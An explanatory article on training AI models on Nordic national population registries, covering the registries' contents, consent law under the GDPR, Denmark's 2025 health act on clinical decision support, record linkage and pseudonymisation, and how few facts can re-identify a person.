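# Training AI Models on National Population Registries: Consent, Linkage, Access Control and Trust

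## What population registries hold and how models learn from them

A population registry is an official record of everyone in a country that the authorities update continuously. The five Nordic countries (Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden, about 27 million people in all) keep registries of residents, births, hospital visits, prescriptions, incomes and schooling, among other things. Each resident has a number that appears in nearly all of them, so researchers can join one person's records across registries and decades. They have long done so, mostly without asking the person. Some have recently begun to train AI models on the same records. These models are designed much like the ones behind chatbots, but they learn patterns in the events of people's lives instead of in text.

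### What the registries record

Everything else in a registry system depends on the register of residents. Denmark set up its Civil Registration System in 1968. *The Danish High Risk and Resilience Study* lists what the system holds: sex, date and place of birth, death or emigration, the identity of parents, siblings, children and spouses, and every address since 1972. The interior ministry and the municipalities maintain it together and update it daily, according to *Using population registers for migration and integration research*. In Sweden, the Tax Agency updates the register.

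*Nordic Health Registry-Based Research* (Laugesen, Ludvigsson and colleagues, 2021) describes the kinds of health registry that all five Nordic countries have. Birth registries hold details of the pregnancy, the delivery and the child. Patient registries hold hospital contacts with their diagnosis codes, and prescription registries hold the medicines that pharmacies dispense. Other registries record cancers and causes of death. Norway has registered cancers since 1952, as *The HUNT study* notes, and Sweden since 1958. Denmark alone has more than 200 registries and databases.

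The social and economic data are more detailed than most people would guess. *Data from other sources*, a list that Statistics Denmark publishes for researchers, includes mortgages, rents in social housing, disability parking permits, and the interest rates on a person's deposits and loans. Records of family ties go back a century, because the Danish National Archives and two universities used AI to transcribe 22,000 handwritten parish registers and so linked 919,768 people born between 1920 and 1959 to their parents.

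Registries hold less information on matters that authorities had no need to record. Laugesen and colleagues point out that data on smoking, drinking and body weight are mostly missing. Patient registries also miss many cases of high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes and asthma, because general practitioners treat these outside hospital. When a person has no recorded diagnosis, a model trained only on hospital records cannot tell whether they are healthy or have a condition that never needed hospital care.

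### Why they cover everyone, and who holds them

People are entered in a registry without signing up. According to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) catalogue entry for the Danish registries, a person's entry opens at birth or immigration and closes at death or emigration. The information added in between is mostly a by-product of administration. Hospitals report their patients so that the state can plan and pay for care, and pharmacies report what they dispense partly because reimbursement depends on it. The cancer registries are an exception, because the countries created them mainly for research. None of the five countries requires a patient's consent before information goes into the national health registries.

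The personal identity number also began as an administrative tool, which the Nordic states introduced to keep track of tax payments. Its ten or eleven digits encode a person's date of birth and sex, and it normally stays the same for life. It became valuable for research because hospitals, schools, banks and tax offices all used the same number. Researchers can therefore join two registries by matching identity numbers instead of guessing from names and birthdays. According to EMA's entry, such linkage is 100% complete in Denmark. Norway founded its patient registry in 1997 but left identity numbers out until 2008, so researchers cannot follow individual patients through the first eleven years in the same way.

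Different offices hold different parts of this information. Vad, Riis and colleagues (2024), in *Secondary use of health data in Nordic co-operation*, name the main keepers of health registries in most of the countries, and *Risk of malignant melanoma and colorectal cancer in Birt-Hogg-Dubé syndrome* names Sweden's. The dates below come from Laugesen and colleagues.

| Country | Identity number since | Hospital registry | Main holder of national health registries |
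|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1968 | Founded 1977, complete from 1978 | Danish Health Data Authority |
| Finland | 1964/1968 | Complete from 1969 | Finnish Institute for Health and Welfare |
| Iceland | 1954 (present form 1987) | Nationwide from 1999 | Directorate of Health |
| Norway | 1964 | Founded 1997, identity numbers from 2008 | Norwegian Institute of Public Health |
| Sweden | 1947 | Founded 1964, nationwide from 1987 | National Board of Health and Welfare |

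National statistics offices hold much of the rest, including data on income and education, and in several countries they also do the linking. Old records, including those of people who have died, remain in the data. According to *Registry data*, the Danish National Archives has collected virtually all relevant registry data since the Danish government began using computers, and files with personal data become freely accessible only after 75 years. *The Danish Chronic Disease Cohort*, a planned research dataset, would cover everyone living or deceased in Denmark since 1975, up to 8.7 million people, compared with a current population of about six million.

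### One person's record in two forms

A doctor who reads a patient's file to treat that patient is making primary use of it. Secondary use is any other use of the file, such as research, statistics or planning. Vad and colleagues' list of secondary uses, taken from the new European health data rules, also includes training AI algorithms. Almost all registry research is secondary use. It runs on microdata, which has one row per person, household or firm, rather than on totals and averages.

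Researchers rarely see microdata with names attached. An invented person, Kirsten Holm, can help illustrate what they see instead. She was born on 14 March 1961, lives in Odense and works as an archive clerk. On 9 May 2012 she went to hospital with a torn calf muscle.

| Form | What a researcher would see |
|---|---|
| As registered | Kirsten Holm, identity number beginning 140361, street address in Odense, archive clerk, torn calf muscle on 9 May 2012 |
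| Pseudonymised | Person K7Q2, woman, born March 1961, Odense, archive clerk, torn calf muscle on 9 May 2012 |
| Anonymous | Women aged 50–54 in southern Denmark with this injury in 2012: 310 |

In the pseudonymised form, a code replaces Kirsten's name, number and street, but the row is still about her, and whoever holds the key can trace K7Q2 back to Kirsten Holm. In Sweden, for example, Statistics Sweden replaces each identity number with another unique number and does not give researchers the key, according to *Neurodevelopmental and psychiatric disorders in females with Turner syndrome*. The anonymous form has no row for Kirsten. She is one of the 310, and nobody can tell from the table that she is there.

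Researchers confuse anonymisation with pseudonymisation. *Continuity of care for patients with chronic disease*, a Norwegian study, reports that the statistics office "anonymized" its data by replacing each national number with a project number, which is pseudonymisation. The difference matters because European data protection law applies to pseudonymised data but not to anonymous data. Data is anonymous only if no one could identify a person from it by means reasonably likely to be used.

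A model of life courses has to be trained on individual records, not totals. A count of 310 injured women, for example, doesn't show what happened to any of them before or after the injury. The people who train these models therefore work with pseudonymised microdata, which is personal data.

### From a life to a set of weights

The first step is to turn Kirsten's rows into something like a text. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, for example, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) did this with Danish records for a model called life2vec. They sorted each person's records by date and translated every record into a short "sentence" of artificial words, or tokens, so that a life became a sequence of sentences. Kirsten's job would become the token POS_9210, her torn muscle the diagnosis category S86, and her income one of 100 levels. Each sentence would also include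 her age and the date, counted in days from the start of 2008.

Other researchers use ordinary text instead of an artificial vocabulary. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) describes a Swedish project that wrote out the records of 6.9 million people this way, so models already trained on human language can take them as input.

In the second step, the model learns to guess hidden tokens. The model is a long series of multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by, called weights, start out more or less random. For life2vec, the computer picked 30% of the tokens in a sequence, blanked out most of them, swapped some for random tokens and left the others unchanged. The model then assigned a probability to every token that might belong in each of those places. Suppose that a blank hides S86 and the model gives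 S86 a probability of 0.02. The usual penalty, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here about 3.9. If the model gave S86 a probability of 1, the loss would be zero.

The third step is the adjustment. For every weight $w$ the computer works out how the loss $L$ would change if that weight were slightly larger, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

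$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. If the same blank came up again, the model might now give S86 a probability of 0.05, for a loss of about 3.0. The computer repeats this process many times over the records of millions of people.

The model has to learn what the tokens mean from the data. The 100 income levels in life2vec started as arbitrary labels, and by the end of training the model had placed them in order from lowest to highest, purely because neighbouring levels appear in similar lives. Researchers hope the model will learn general patterns like this. Kirsten's torn muscle changed a great many weights very slightly, and her contribution usually can't be distinguished from everyone else's. But details of a single record can sometimes stay in the weights, which is called memorisation.

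Some models learn by filling in blanks in a life record, while others see the record up to some date and predict what comes next. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* presents Delphi-2M, a model of the second kind, which predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases from a person's earlier ones. ScienceNews.dk's *A ChatGPT for your health* compares this to how a language model goes through a paragraph. Such a model can also generate an invented future for a person by drawing one event after another from its own predictions. Life2vec cannot do this, according to *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025).

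After this general training, or pre-training, researchers usually fine-tune the model by training it further on one particular question. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (2026) describes a Dutch fertility project whose model has 8 million weights. The team first fitted the weights to about 19 million life sequences, then adjusted all of them again to predict births. At the usual four bytes per number, the weights take up about 32 megabytes, small enough to fit on a memory stick. A person's sequence also includes events from the lives of parents and partners, so leaving someone's own sequence out of the training data would not keep that person's life out of the model.

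Researchers test whether a model has learned general patterns by running it on people who were not in its training data. Savcisens and colleagues trained life2vec on 2,276,460 people and held back two further groups of 487,812 each. Models described as "trained on a national registry" are rarely trained on the whole population. The three life2vec groups total 3.25 million people, well short of the six million in the Danish registries, because the team kept only residents aged 25 to 65 with regular labour records in 2015.

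### Why a trained model is an unusual research result

Conventional registry studies also start from very large numbers of people. Laugesen and colleagues cite two that followed 1.6 million Nordic infants to see whether taking a common type of antidepressant during pregnancy harms the child. The absolute risk of one rare lung condition was 3 per 1,000 after use in late pregnancy, against 1.2 per 1,000 otherwise. Figures like these can leave the secure research environment (the controlled computer system where approved users analyse microdata without taking it away) because anyone who checks them can see that they do not identify any infant.

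The number of variables does not distinguish a foundation model either. For *A clinical decision support tool for accurate hip fracture prediction*, published in August 2026, Swedish researchers defined 139,980 variables on 3.5 million people. Because they only needed to predict hip fractures, they could drop nearly all of these variables. A version with 35 variables did almost as well as one with 2,500.

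Foundation models have a broader purpose. The University of Helsinki's *Rise to Challenge funding for building the world's first nationwide foundation model* defines a health foundation model as a large system that learns general patterns and that others can then adapt to a wide range of uses. The announcement concerns FINe-Health, a project that aims to predict the risk of more than 200 conditions for every living person in Finland. It grew out of a collection of 19 national data sources on 5.6 million people, Computer Weekly reported in July 2026. This breadth is intentional, but it is hard to reconcile with the way Nordic authorities grant access. Vad and colleagues describe a shared principle of data minimisation, which requires researchers to show that the data they request are necessary for a stated purpose. An official reviewing the hip study can at least ask whether a given variable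 is relevant to fractures. When the purpose is to learn general patterns of health, it is hard to think of a variable that an official could reject as unnecessary.

The other difficulty is sharing the finished model. The antidepressant study only had to publish a few numbers, but a foundation model is useful mainly when other people can run it. Arto Klami, a computer scientist on the Finnish project, says that for real impact the team needs to build its model into existing research and clinical workflows. A doctor in Oulu cannot consult a model on a server restricted to approved researchers. The model would have to leave that server, or at least answer queries from outside it. But it is a file of millions of numbers fitted to the records of millions of people, and no one can read through it as they would a table to check that Kirsten Holm's data is not in there. Savcisens and colleagues evidently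 took this risk seriously, since they state that using life2vec to get at individual data it may have memorised is "strictly disallowed".

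## Use without individual consent

The researchers who trained life2vec did not need consent from the people whose records they used. Nordic law instead requires a statute that permits the use, a research purpose of value to the public, approval from an authority or an ethics committee, and safeguards such as pseudonymisation. Lawmakers designed these rules for studies that produce tables and articles. Whether the rules also cover a model that doctors might one day consult depends on what counts as research, a question that has already led Denmark to change its law.

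### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. It has applied in Denmark, Finland and Sweden since May 2018, and Norway and Iceland adopted it that July as members of the European Economic Area, according to Vad and colleagues. Consent is only one of six grounds on which the GDPR allows the use of personal data. Public universities and statistics offices usually rely on another, a task in the public interest. Health data need a further justification, because Article 9 prohibits their use unless a listed exception applies. That prohibition does not cover income and school records.

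Three provisions matter most for registry research:

- **Article 5(1)(b)** sets out purpose limitation. Whoever collects personal data must do so for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not reuse the data in a way incompatible with them. Research that follows Article 89 counts as compatible. The hospital in Odense recorded Kirsten Holm's torn muscle in order to treat her, and researchers may use that record without showing that their study has anything to do with her treatment.
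- **Article 9(2)(j)** lifts the prohibition on health data where research needs them, but only on the basis of an EU or national law. That law must be proportionate to its aim and contain specific measures to protect people.
- **Article 89(1)** requires safeguards, above all data minimisation. Researchers should pseudonymise the data if the study still works that way, and use anonymous data if those would do.

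The research rules also limit people's rights over their data. Article 89(2) lets each country restrict the rights to see one's data, correct it and object to its use. The right to erasure under Article 17 does not apply where deletion would make the research impossible or seriously impair it.

Article 9(2)(j) of the GDPR requires a supporting national law, so the regulation has produced five different permission systems. Vad and colleagues add that the individual offices holding the data also interpret the GDPR differently, which slows cross-border studies.

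### Five permission systems

Section 10 of Denmark's Data Protection Act allows researchers to use health data without consent if they use it solely for statistical or scientific studies of significant importance to society, and if the studies need the data. Under section 10(2), nobody may later use the data for anything except science or statistics.

Who approves a Danish project depends on where the data come from. The explanatory remarks in Indenrigs- og Sundhedsministeriet's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af sundhedsloven, lov om apoteksvirksomhed* (2025), a bill from the Interior and Health Ministry, describe the rules for patient records. An ethics committee decides on projects that fall under the research ethics acts. For other projects, the regional council has 35 days to judge whether a specific project is of significant interest to society. Even if the council approved, the office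 that holds the records could refuse, because the approval was only a recommendation. A study that uses only registry data usually needs no ethics committee approval.

Finland's 2019 Act on the Secondary Use of Health and Social Data created a central office, Findata, which issues permits when a project needs data from several holders. In Sweden, any research on sensitive personal data first needs approval from the Swedish Ethical Review Authority, which must find that the scientific value outweighs the risk to people's health, safety and privacy. Each agency that holds data then decides under the secrecy laws whether to release it, so a project with ethics approval can still be refused data.

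Norway's Health Research Act requires consent by default but allows exceptions for research of significant interest to society. Iceland's 2014 act on health research lets the National Bioethics Committee approve studies that use existing records without consent.

| Country | Who decides | Is consent needed for registry research? | Can a person opt out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | The registry's holder; a regional council or ethics committee for patient records | No | Not from registry research, but yes for tissue samples and genetic data |
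| Finland | Findata, when data come from several holders | No | Only by objecting on personal grounds, which the authority can reject |
| Sweden | Ethical Review Authority, then each agency holding data | Not if the ethics authority approves the study without it | Not from the national health registries, but yes from the quality registries that clinics run |
| Norway | Regional ethics committee, then the registry's holder or the national Health Data Service | In principle yes, with exceptions that cover most registry studies | From some registries |
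| Iceland | National Bioethics Committee, with a say for the Data Protection Authority | Not for approved studies of existing records | From research on stored clinical samples |

Opt-out rights follow little logic. Danish patients can stop a clinician from looking up certain records during treatment and can restrict their genetic data to use in treatment, but they cannot opt out of research that uses their hospital or prescription records. The European Health Data Space will add an EU-wide opt-out for health data.

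### The arguments about consent

The main argument for doing without consent concerns the people who would be missing. Take a medicine that has no effect on some rare disease. Suppose that 80% of people agree to join a study, but only 60% of those who both take the medicine and have the disease, perhaps because they are too ill to answer letters. Researchers compare the odds of disease among users with the odds among non-users. With complete data the ratio would be 1. Among those who agreed it is

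$$1 \times \frac{0.6 \times 0.8}{0.8 \times 0.8} = 0.75$$

Differences between people who consent and people who decline can make a useless medicine appear to cut the odds of disease by a quarter. Recruiting more people would not correct this error.

This is a strong argument against opt-in consent but a much weaker one against an opt-out, since most people never opt out. If 95% of the ill users and 98% of everyone else stayed in, the same calculation would give 0.97. Model builders also exclude people for their own reasons. The life2vec team used little more than half of the Danish population, but they could at least describe whom they had left out by age and work record, while people who refuse leave no explanation.

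Asking for individual consent before every study is impractical. Researchers would have to write to six million residents each time, and they cannot ask the dead, who make up a good part of the planned Danish Chronic Disease Cohort and whom Danish data protection law covers for ten years after death. A single refusal that applies to all later studies is much easier to organise, and Danish patients already have a register in which they can record that their tissue is for treatment only. Impracticality is therefore a very weak argument against offering a general opt-out.

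The opposing argument, based on autonomy, is that people should decide whether to share facts about their bodies and families, even if sharing them does no harm. Defenders of registry research usually reply that it has no consequences for the individual. Researchers see a code such as K7Q2 instead of the name Kirsten Holm, and no office makes decisions about her based on their study. In Denmark, this reply holds because section 10(2) bars the use of research data for any other purpose. But it doesn't address the concerns of someone who objects to the research itself, whatever its consequences.

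Opponents also point to unforeseen uses. In 2012 Kirsten could not have guessed that a calf injury might help to train an AI model. Asking for her consent then would not have helped much, because the form would have had to cover things nobody had invented, and signing it would not have been informed consent in any useful sense. For an ordinary study, review by a committee just before the project begins seems better, because the committee knows far more than she did. With a foundation model, however, the committee often cannot tell what people will do with the result. Doctors in England objected on similar grounds to Foresight, a model trained on records that the health service had made available for covid research.

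### Does a general-purpose model have a purpose?

Danish law on patient records requires a specific research project. Under a draft order, *Bekendtgørelse om Ét Kontaktpunkt*, applicants to Denmark's planned single contact point for health data would have to describe the project's purpose, its interest to society, the data they want and how long they need them. In some cases they would also have to explain why they are not seeking consent. The required information does not include what the project will produce or who will use it afterwards. This omission matters little for a table of infection rates, but a model can remain useful and retain traces of its training data long after the stated period ends.

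A foundation model can still satisfy such a rule if its makers describe it as an experiment. For example, life2vec fits a specific, answerable question such as "Can a model trained on life sequences predict early death better than existing methods?" The GDPR's preamble helps because it says authorities should interpret "scientific research" broadly and include technological development. Sweden's ethics act also counts development work on a scientific basis as research.

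A project's purpose is hard to describe when the aim is a model that others will adapt to their own uses, because those uses have not yet been chosen. The Swedish authority would have to weigh scientific value against risk without knowing much about either. The problem is more acute in Finland. Under the 2019 act as passed, Findata can release individual-level data for scientific research, but it can provide only aggregate statistics for "development and innovation". Nobody can train a life-course model on aggregates, so a Finnish foundation model has to qualify as scientific research or do without individual-level data.

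The most defensible approach is probably to treat training as one project and each later adaptation as another, with its own application. The Danish draft order comes close to this by requiring applicants to file a supplementary application when the purpose or planned use changes. This works as long as the model stays where the authority can monitor its use. Once a hospital or company has its own copy of the weights, the authority depends on that organization to report new uses.

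### Where research ends

The Danish Data Protection Agency, Datatilsynet, reads the word "solely" in section 10 strictly. It had accepted the section as a basis for a covid vaccine study, but later said this reasoning did not extend to drug trials in general, because supervising a trial is partly administrative. When this became known in 2023, authorities stopped passing registry data to drug trials. If safety monitoring in a drug trial is too administrative for section 10, software that recommends a treatment for a particular patient fits the section even less.

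Commercial development raises the issue earlier, before any patient is involved. Den Juridiske Arbejdsgruppe for Sundhedsforskning's *Vejledning til sagsbehandlere om pseudonymiserede og anonymiserede oplysninger i sundhedsforskningsprojekter* (2023), guidance from a legal working group of Danish regions and universities, describes a researcher who wanted to share about 30,000 scans of vertebrae with a private company that would train an AI product. The researcher thought the scans were anonymous. If they were, the question of purpose would not have arisen. The region's lawyers started from the view that they were not, because images used to teach a model to recognise an abnormality have to differ from one another, and a doctor might remember an unusual one. The researchers replied that no one would. The lawyers' point applies at least as well to registries, where the rare combinations of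 events that a model could learn from are also the ones that single people out.

### Denmark's bill L 182

The Interior and Health Ministry wanted to use research data in decision support software, which gives clinicians recommendations about a patient, and to keep improving that software by training AI algorithms on the data. Two provisions in Danish law allowed some of this, but both were too narrow. Under one, the minister could let clinicians use other patients' pseudonymised records for decision support, but no minister had ever done so. The other allowed research data to inform a patient's own treatment, but only with that patient's consent.

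The ministry therefore put a new section 48 e into L 182, a health bill introduced on 27 March 2025. The section permits the use of personal data, including health data, for decision support in patient treatment. Subsection 2 extends this to data that researchers had earlier processed under section 10, which removes the one-way condition for this purpose. The speech introducing the bill, Folketinget's *Fremsættelsestale*, described the aim as turning research results directly into clinical practice. The potential benefit to patients is real, but the change also weakens the old reply to the autonomy argument, because data that people gave up without being asked can now shape how a hospital treats them and others.

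Kirsten Normann Andersen, a member of parliament for the Socialist People's Party, asked how the government would inform patients about the use of their data in AI models and secure them a right to refuse it. Health minister Løhde (2025) replied in *L 182*, a written answer of 12 May, that the bill would not let patients opt out of the use of such data as clinical decision support. The minister reasoned that the data would be pseudonymised and minimised, and then called them "aggregated" data that nobody could trace to a single person. Pseudonymised data are not aggregated, and they can be traced to a person. The minister did not say how patients would learn that a model had used their records.

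Eight days later, Parliament's health committee (Folketingets Sundhedsudvalg) issued its report, *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om ændring af sundhedsloven, lov om apoteksvirksomhed* (2025). The Social Democrats, Venstre, the Moderates and Normann Andersen's party recommended passing the bill unchanged. Seven parties wanted to split it into three, and two of them, Liberal Alliance and the Red-Green Alliance, said they would vote against it if it was not split. Løhde assured the committee that the bill gave no new actors access to health data.

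The report also includes a statement from Statistics Denmark that it may not let anyone use data collected for statistics for other purposes, which restricts the reform considerably. The office said this could rule out, for example, developing algorithms to support decisions about treating specific patients. A hospital could therefore have a legal basis for a model built on diagnoses and prescriptions but still be unable to use one like life2vec, which also learned from jobs and incomes.

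Parliament passed L 182 as Act 717 of 20 June 2025. The enacted text, Folketinget's *Lov om ændring af sundhedsloven, lov om apoteksvirksomhed og lov om videnskabsetisk*, keeps the substance of section 48 e, with no opt-out. The new section 48 d requires data holders to share health data for research whenever the law allows them to, unless the extra work clearly outweighs the recipient's interest. Most of the act took effect on 1 July 2025, but it left the minister to set the starting date for sections 48 a to 48 e and to write detailed rules for decision support.

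A draft of those rules went out for comment in December 2025, and its annex listed 140 data sources. The Danish College of General Practitioners (DSAM) responded in its *Høringssvar vedr. Bekendtgørelse om behandling af personoplysninger til brug for beslutningsstøtte*. It quoted the ministry's statement in the covering letter that patients need not consent to the collection of their data for decision support and cannot refuse it, but can refuse to have a clinician use decision support in their own treatment. The College welcomed the option to refuse its use in treatment, but pointed out that the draft order did not include this option and that it could not find it in the Health Act either. It asked for a binding right to refuse and a way to register a refusal online, because software may already have sorted a patient's case before the patient arrives.

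The letter's compromise protects people from a model's advice, which helps those who worry about a computer influencing their doctor. But it leaves people's records in the model's training data, so it offers nothing to those who don't want to be included.

The draft also required pseudonymisation and data minimisation, and it covered only authorised health professionals. KL, the association of Danish municipalities, objected in its *Høringssvar vedr. bekendtgørelse om behandling af personoplysninger til brug for beslutningsstøtte* (2026) that care assistants would be unable to use the tools.

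### Withdrawal after training

Suppose Denmark did give Kirsten Holm a right to withdraw, and she used it after a model had trained on her record. The office that holds the key could find her code, K7Q2, and delete her row from the research dataset. It would also have to search her relatives' records if the project, like the Dutch fertility model, had copied events from her life into theirs.

Removing Kirsten's record from the model's weights is harder. Her record changed them slightly at one point in the training, and every later adjustment, including those from other people's records, built on that change, so nobody can simply subtract her contribution at the end. The certain way to remove it is to train the model again without her record. Researchers have proposed methods that need less computation, known as machine unlearning, which alter a finished model so that it behaves roughly as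 if a record had never been there, but it is difficult to prove that they have worked.

Retraining the model after every withdrawal would soon become unmanageable. If one in a thousand of the people in life2vec's training group withdrew over a year, that would make about 2,300 requests, or six a day. Under a workable right to withdraw, the team would collect requests and apply them all when it trains the next version. Until then, the old model would stay in use with Kirsten's record in it, and if copies had left the research environment, someone would have to replace those too.

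The law is least restrictive while a model is used only for research, because the GDPR has a research exception to the right to erasure. Moving the same model into patient care arguably gives people stronger rights, since treating patients is not research. How much this matters depends on whether the model's weights count as personal data.

Danske Regioner's *Åben dagsorden* (2026), a board agenda from the association of Danish regions, describes a general bill on AI in public administration that the Digitalisation Ministry circulated on 12 February 2026. The bill would let ministers make exceptions to several GDPR rights, partly to save authorities work and partly because the way AI systems are built can make requests for erasure or access hard to honour. For someone in Kirsten's position, an opt-out that officials check before training begins would be more useful than a right to erasure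 afterwards.

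## Linking records and recognising people

The easiest time to honour a refusal from Kirsten Holm would be just before an office links her records. Until then, her hospital, tax and school records are stored separately under her identity number. Afterwards they are stored together under a code, and nobody on the research team knows which code is hers. The code protects her identity well against a careless researcher, but much less well against someone who already knows a few facts about her.

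### From application to linked file

A Danish team that wanted to find out whether muscle injuries reduce people's earnings would start with a project proposal. Statistics Denmark's *How to create a project proposal* requires the team to describe its purpose, the population it wants to study and the work's importance to society, and to set an end date at most ten years ahead. The team then chooses "data packages", which are groups of registers on one subject, and justifies each choice. Once Statistics Denmark has approved a package, the team may order any register in it.

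Other offices decide separately about their own data. According to Statistics Denmark, the Danish Health Data Authority makes no agreement until Statistics Denmark has approved the project, but it bills researchers for its review even if Statistics Denmark then rejects the project. A team that wants family ties back to 1953 also needs permission from the National Archives, which must ask the Data Protection Agency and the civil registry. That adds one to three months. The Archives individually approve each researcher, who must give a civil registration number and home address and may not identify people in the data.

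Finland has centralised more of this in one permit office, Findata. Statistics Finland links other authorities' data with its own, but only after receiving copies of the other authorities' licences, according to its *Combining of data with other data*.

Next, each holder extracts its part of the data, keeping the identity numbers so that the linking office can match the rows. According to Statistics Denmark's *Introduktion til Forskningsservice i Danmarks Statistik* (2018), when outside data arrive, an employee looks through the file for anything that could point to a person, such as free-text survey answers, and deletes or recodes it. Researchers have to help with this. *Upload of external data*, Steno Diabetes Center Aarhus' guide for its own staff, calls for a complete list of variables that marks the ones Statistics Denmark needs to de-identify.

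The office then links the files and replaces every identity number with a neutral serial number. It usually keeps a separate file for each register, and the team can merge these as needed using the shared serial numbers. Kirsten is now K7Q2 in both the injury file and the income file.

The office keeps the key, the table that pairs identity numbers with codes, away from the researchers, and some offices destroy it. For *Psychiatric comorbidity and risk of premature mortality and suicide*, a study of Swedes born between 1932 and 1995, an independent government agency merged the registries and immediately destroyed the key. According to the study, this is why it did not need patients' informed consent.

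Destroying the key rules out one kind of leak, but then nobody can add next year's diagnoses to the right rows or find Kirsten's row if she later withdraws. A team that plans to retrain a model every year on new data will therefore want the office to keep the key, possibly for decades.

Codes can also contain errors. Finland's statistics office is replacing all the pseudonyms in its research system by 31 December 2026, and Statistics Finland's *Information on changes to pseudonyms* (2026) lists the problems. The old method sometimes gave the same pseudonym to different values. About 3,000 people have more than one pseudonym. Some older files have a self-employed person's identity code in the field for a business number, which breaks the link between old and new codes. An epidemiologist can tolerate errors on this scale. But if two people share a code, a life-course model will train on their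 records as if they were one life, and if one person has two codes, it will train on that person's records as if they were two lives with unexplained gaps.

### Why projects get separate codes and extracts

In a second project, say on household debt, Kirsten might be T3M8 instead of K7Q2. Someone who works on both projects then cannot link her injury and debt records by matching codes. If the injury file leaks, it exposes data on calf muscles and wages but not on debts, psychiatric admissions or school grades. Under Statistics Denmark's *Rules for data safety under the microdata scheme* (2022), the managers of Danish project databases also may not try to link data from different projects.

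Most of this protection comes from keeping the extracts small. Using different codes helps only if the files have little else in common, because anyone can also match rows on birth month, municipality and admission dates. A foundation model needs one large extract that uses the same code for each person throughout, so anyone who recognises Kirsten as K7Q2 in that file can find all her records in it.

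### FinRegistry and the request for everything

FinRegistry is a large extract of this kind, a research dataset from 19 Finnish registries made for developing statistical and machine learning models (Viippola, Kuitunen and colleagues, 2023, *Data Resource Profile*). It includes hospital visits since 1969, marriages since 1971, social assistance since 1985 and laboratory results since 2014, along with education, occupation, earnings and the map coordinates of people's homes. Pseudonymous codes connect each person's records, and the dataset also links relatives to one another.

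*Deep learning-based prediction of one-year mortality in Finland* counts 7,166,416 people in FinRegistry. That is more than the 5.6 million, roughly the population of Finland, in Computer Weekly's *Finland bets industrial recovery on health AI, maths and quantum*. Of the people in the dataset, 5,339,804 lived in Finland on 1 January 2010. The other 1,826,612, about a quarter, are included because they are parents, children, siblings or spouses of those residents. By that date they had died, were living abroad or had not yet been born. The project excluded people whose details the authorities keep secret for their safety.

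The Finnish Institute for Health and Welfare, the population data agency, the pension centre and Statistics Finland all had to agree to this. Other researchers can now apply to Findata for nearly all the same data, and to Statistics Finland for data on education, occupation and socioeconomic status. Findata grants fixed-term permits and sends the data to a secure computing environment.

Any of these offices would find it hard to apply data minimisation. Denmark's version, a "need to know" rule, requires the requested data to be in reasonable proportion to the project description. FinRegistry aims to model the relationship between health and "various risk factors", a description broad enough to cover almost any variable. One study that used the data tested 2,890 possible predictors of whether people took a first covid vaccine. Viippola and colleagues also report work on compressing all of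 FinRegistry into embeddings, short lists of numbers that each summarise a person. FINe-Health will request equally broad data.

Researchers have a good reason to ask for data without choosing the variables in advance, since choosing them would build their own guesses into the model, and part of the point is to find patterns that nobody guessed. But a rule that accepts "we do not know yet what matters" as sufficient justification would allow every request. The Danish data packages have a milder form of this weakness, since officials approve a subject area and the team then picks registers from it. Projects with strong professional arguments can also get full register extracts.

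Officials could instead ask how precise each variable needs to be. FinRegistry uses home coordinates partly to attach facts about the neighbourhood, such as how urban it is and how much alcohol residents drink on average. The linking office could attach those facts itself and then delete the coordinates. The model would lose little information, and a row would no longer identify a particular house, though an unusual combination of neighbourhood facts might still reveal the area.

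### How few facts single out one person

Statistics Denmark does not treat pseudonymised microdata as anonymous. According to its 2018 introduction, it keeps these data on its own machines because they are generally so detailed that removing the identity number cannot rule out identification.

Two standard ideas make this measurable. Let $Q$ be the facts about a person that an outsider might plausibly know, such as sex and month of birth. For each record $r$, count the records that look the same on those facts:

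$$n(r) = \#\{\,s : s_Q = r_Q\,\}$$

A record is unique if $n(r) = 1$. A dataset is $k$-anonymous if $n(r) \geq k$ for every record, so someone who knows the facts in $Q$ cannot narrow the search to fewer than $k$ people. If they then guess, they are right with probability at most $1/k$.

The choice of $k$ is a convention. *PrivMeSA* (2026), which measures how much a medical AI system reveals about patients, counts groups of ten or fewer as re-identifiable because the US agency that runs Medicare suppresses table cells with fewer than 11 patients. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) notes that Ontario's information commissioner uses a risk threshold of 0.09, which also corresponds to a group size of about 11.

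A simple calculation for Denmark assumes that six million people are spread evenly over 960 birth months (80 years), two sexes and 98 municipalities.

| What someone knows about a person | People who fit, on average |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6,000,000 |
| Month and year of birth | 6,250 |
| The same, and sex | 3,125 |
| The same, and municipality | 32 |
| The same, and one hospital event that 1 person in 100 has had | 0.3 |

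Kirsten's own row always matches her description. About 31 other people share her birth month, sex and municipality, and each has a 1% chance of having had the same event. The expected number of other matches is therefore about a third of a person, and the chance that there are none is $0.99^{31}$, or about 73%. Someone who knows these four ordinary facts about Kirsten would usually find only her row.

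Because people are not spread evenly across the country, Kirsten is safer than average in Odense. The city has about 200,000 residents, so roughly 104 people there would share her birth month and sex, and about one of them would also share the event. On the island of Læsø, which has fewer than 2,000 residents, birth month and sex are often enough to identify someone, even without a hospital visit.

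Dates remove most of the protection of living in a large town. Suppose the hospital event could have happened at any time in a ten-year period, and a former colleague remembers the month because Kirsten missed a conference. There are 120 months in ten years, so the expected number of other matches in Odense falls from about one to less than 0.01. The life2vec team recorded dates to the day. They cannot simply drop the dates, because a model of life courses learns from the order and timing of events.

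A long sequence doesn't even require a birth month or a place. If each of several events has happened to one person in 100, and the events are independent of one another, the number of Danes who have had $m$ particular events is

$$6{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01^m$$

The formula gives a group of six people for three events and 0.06 for four. The true groups are larger because real events are not independent. For example, people with diabetes also tend to have eye examinations and kidney trouble. But most people in a registry have far more than four events.

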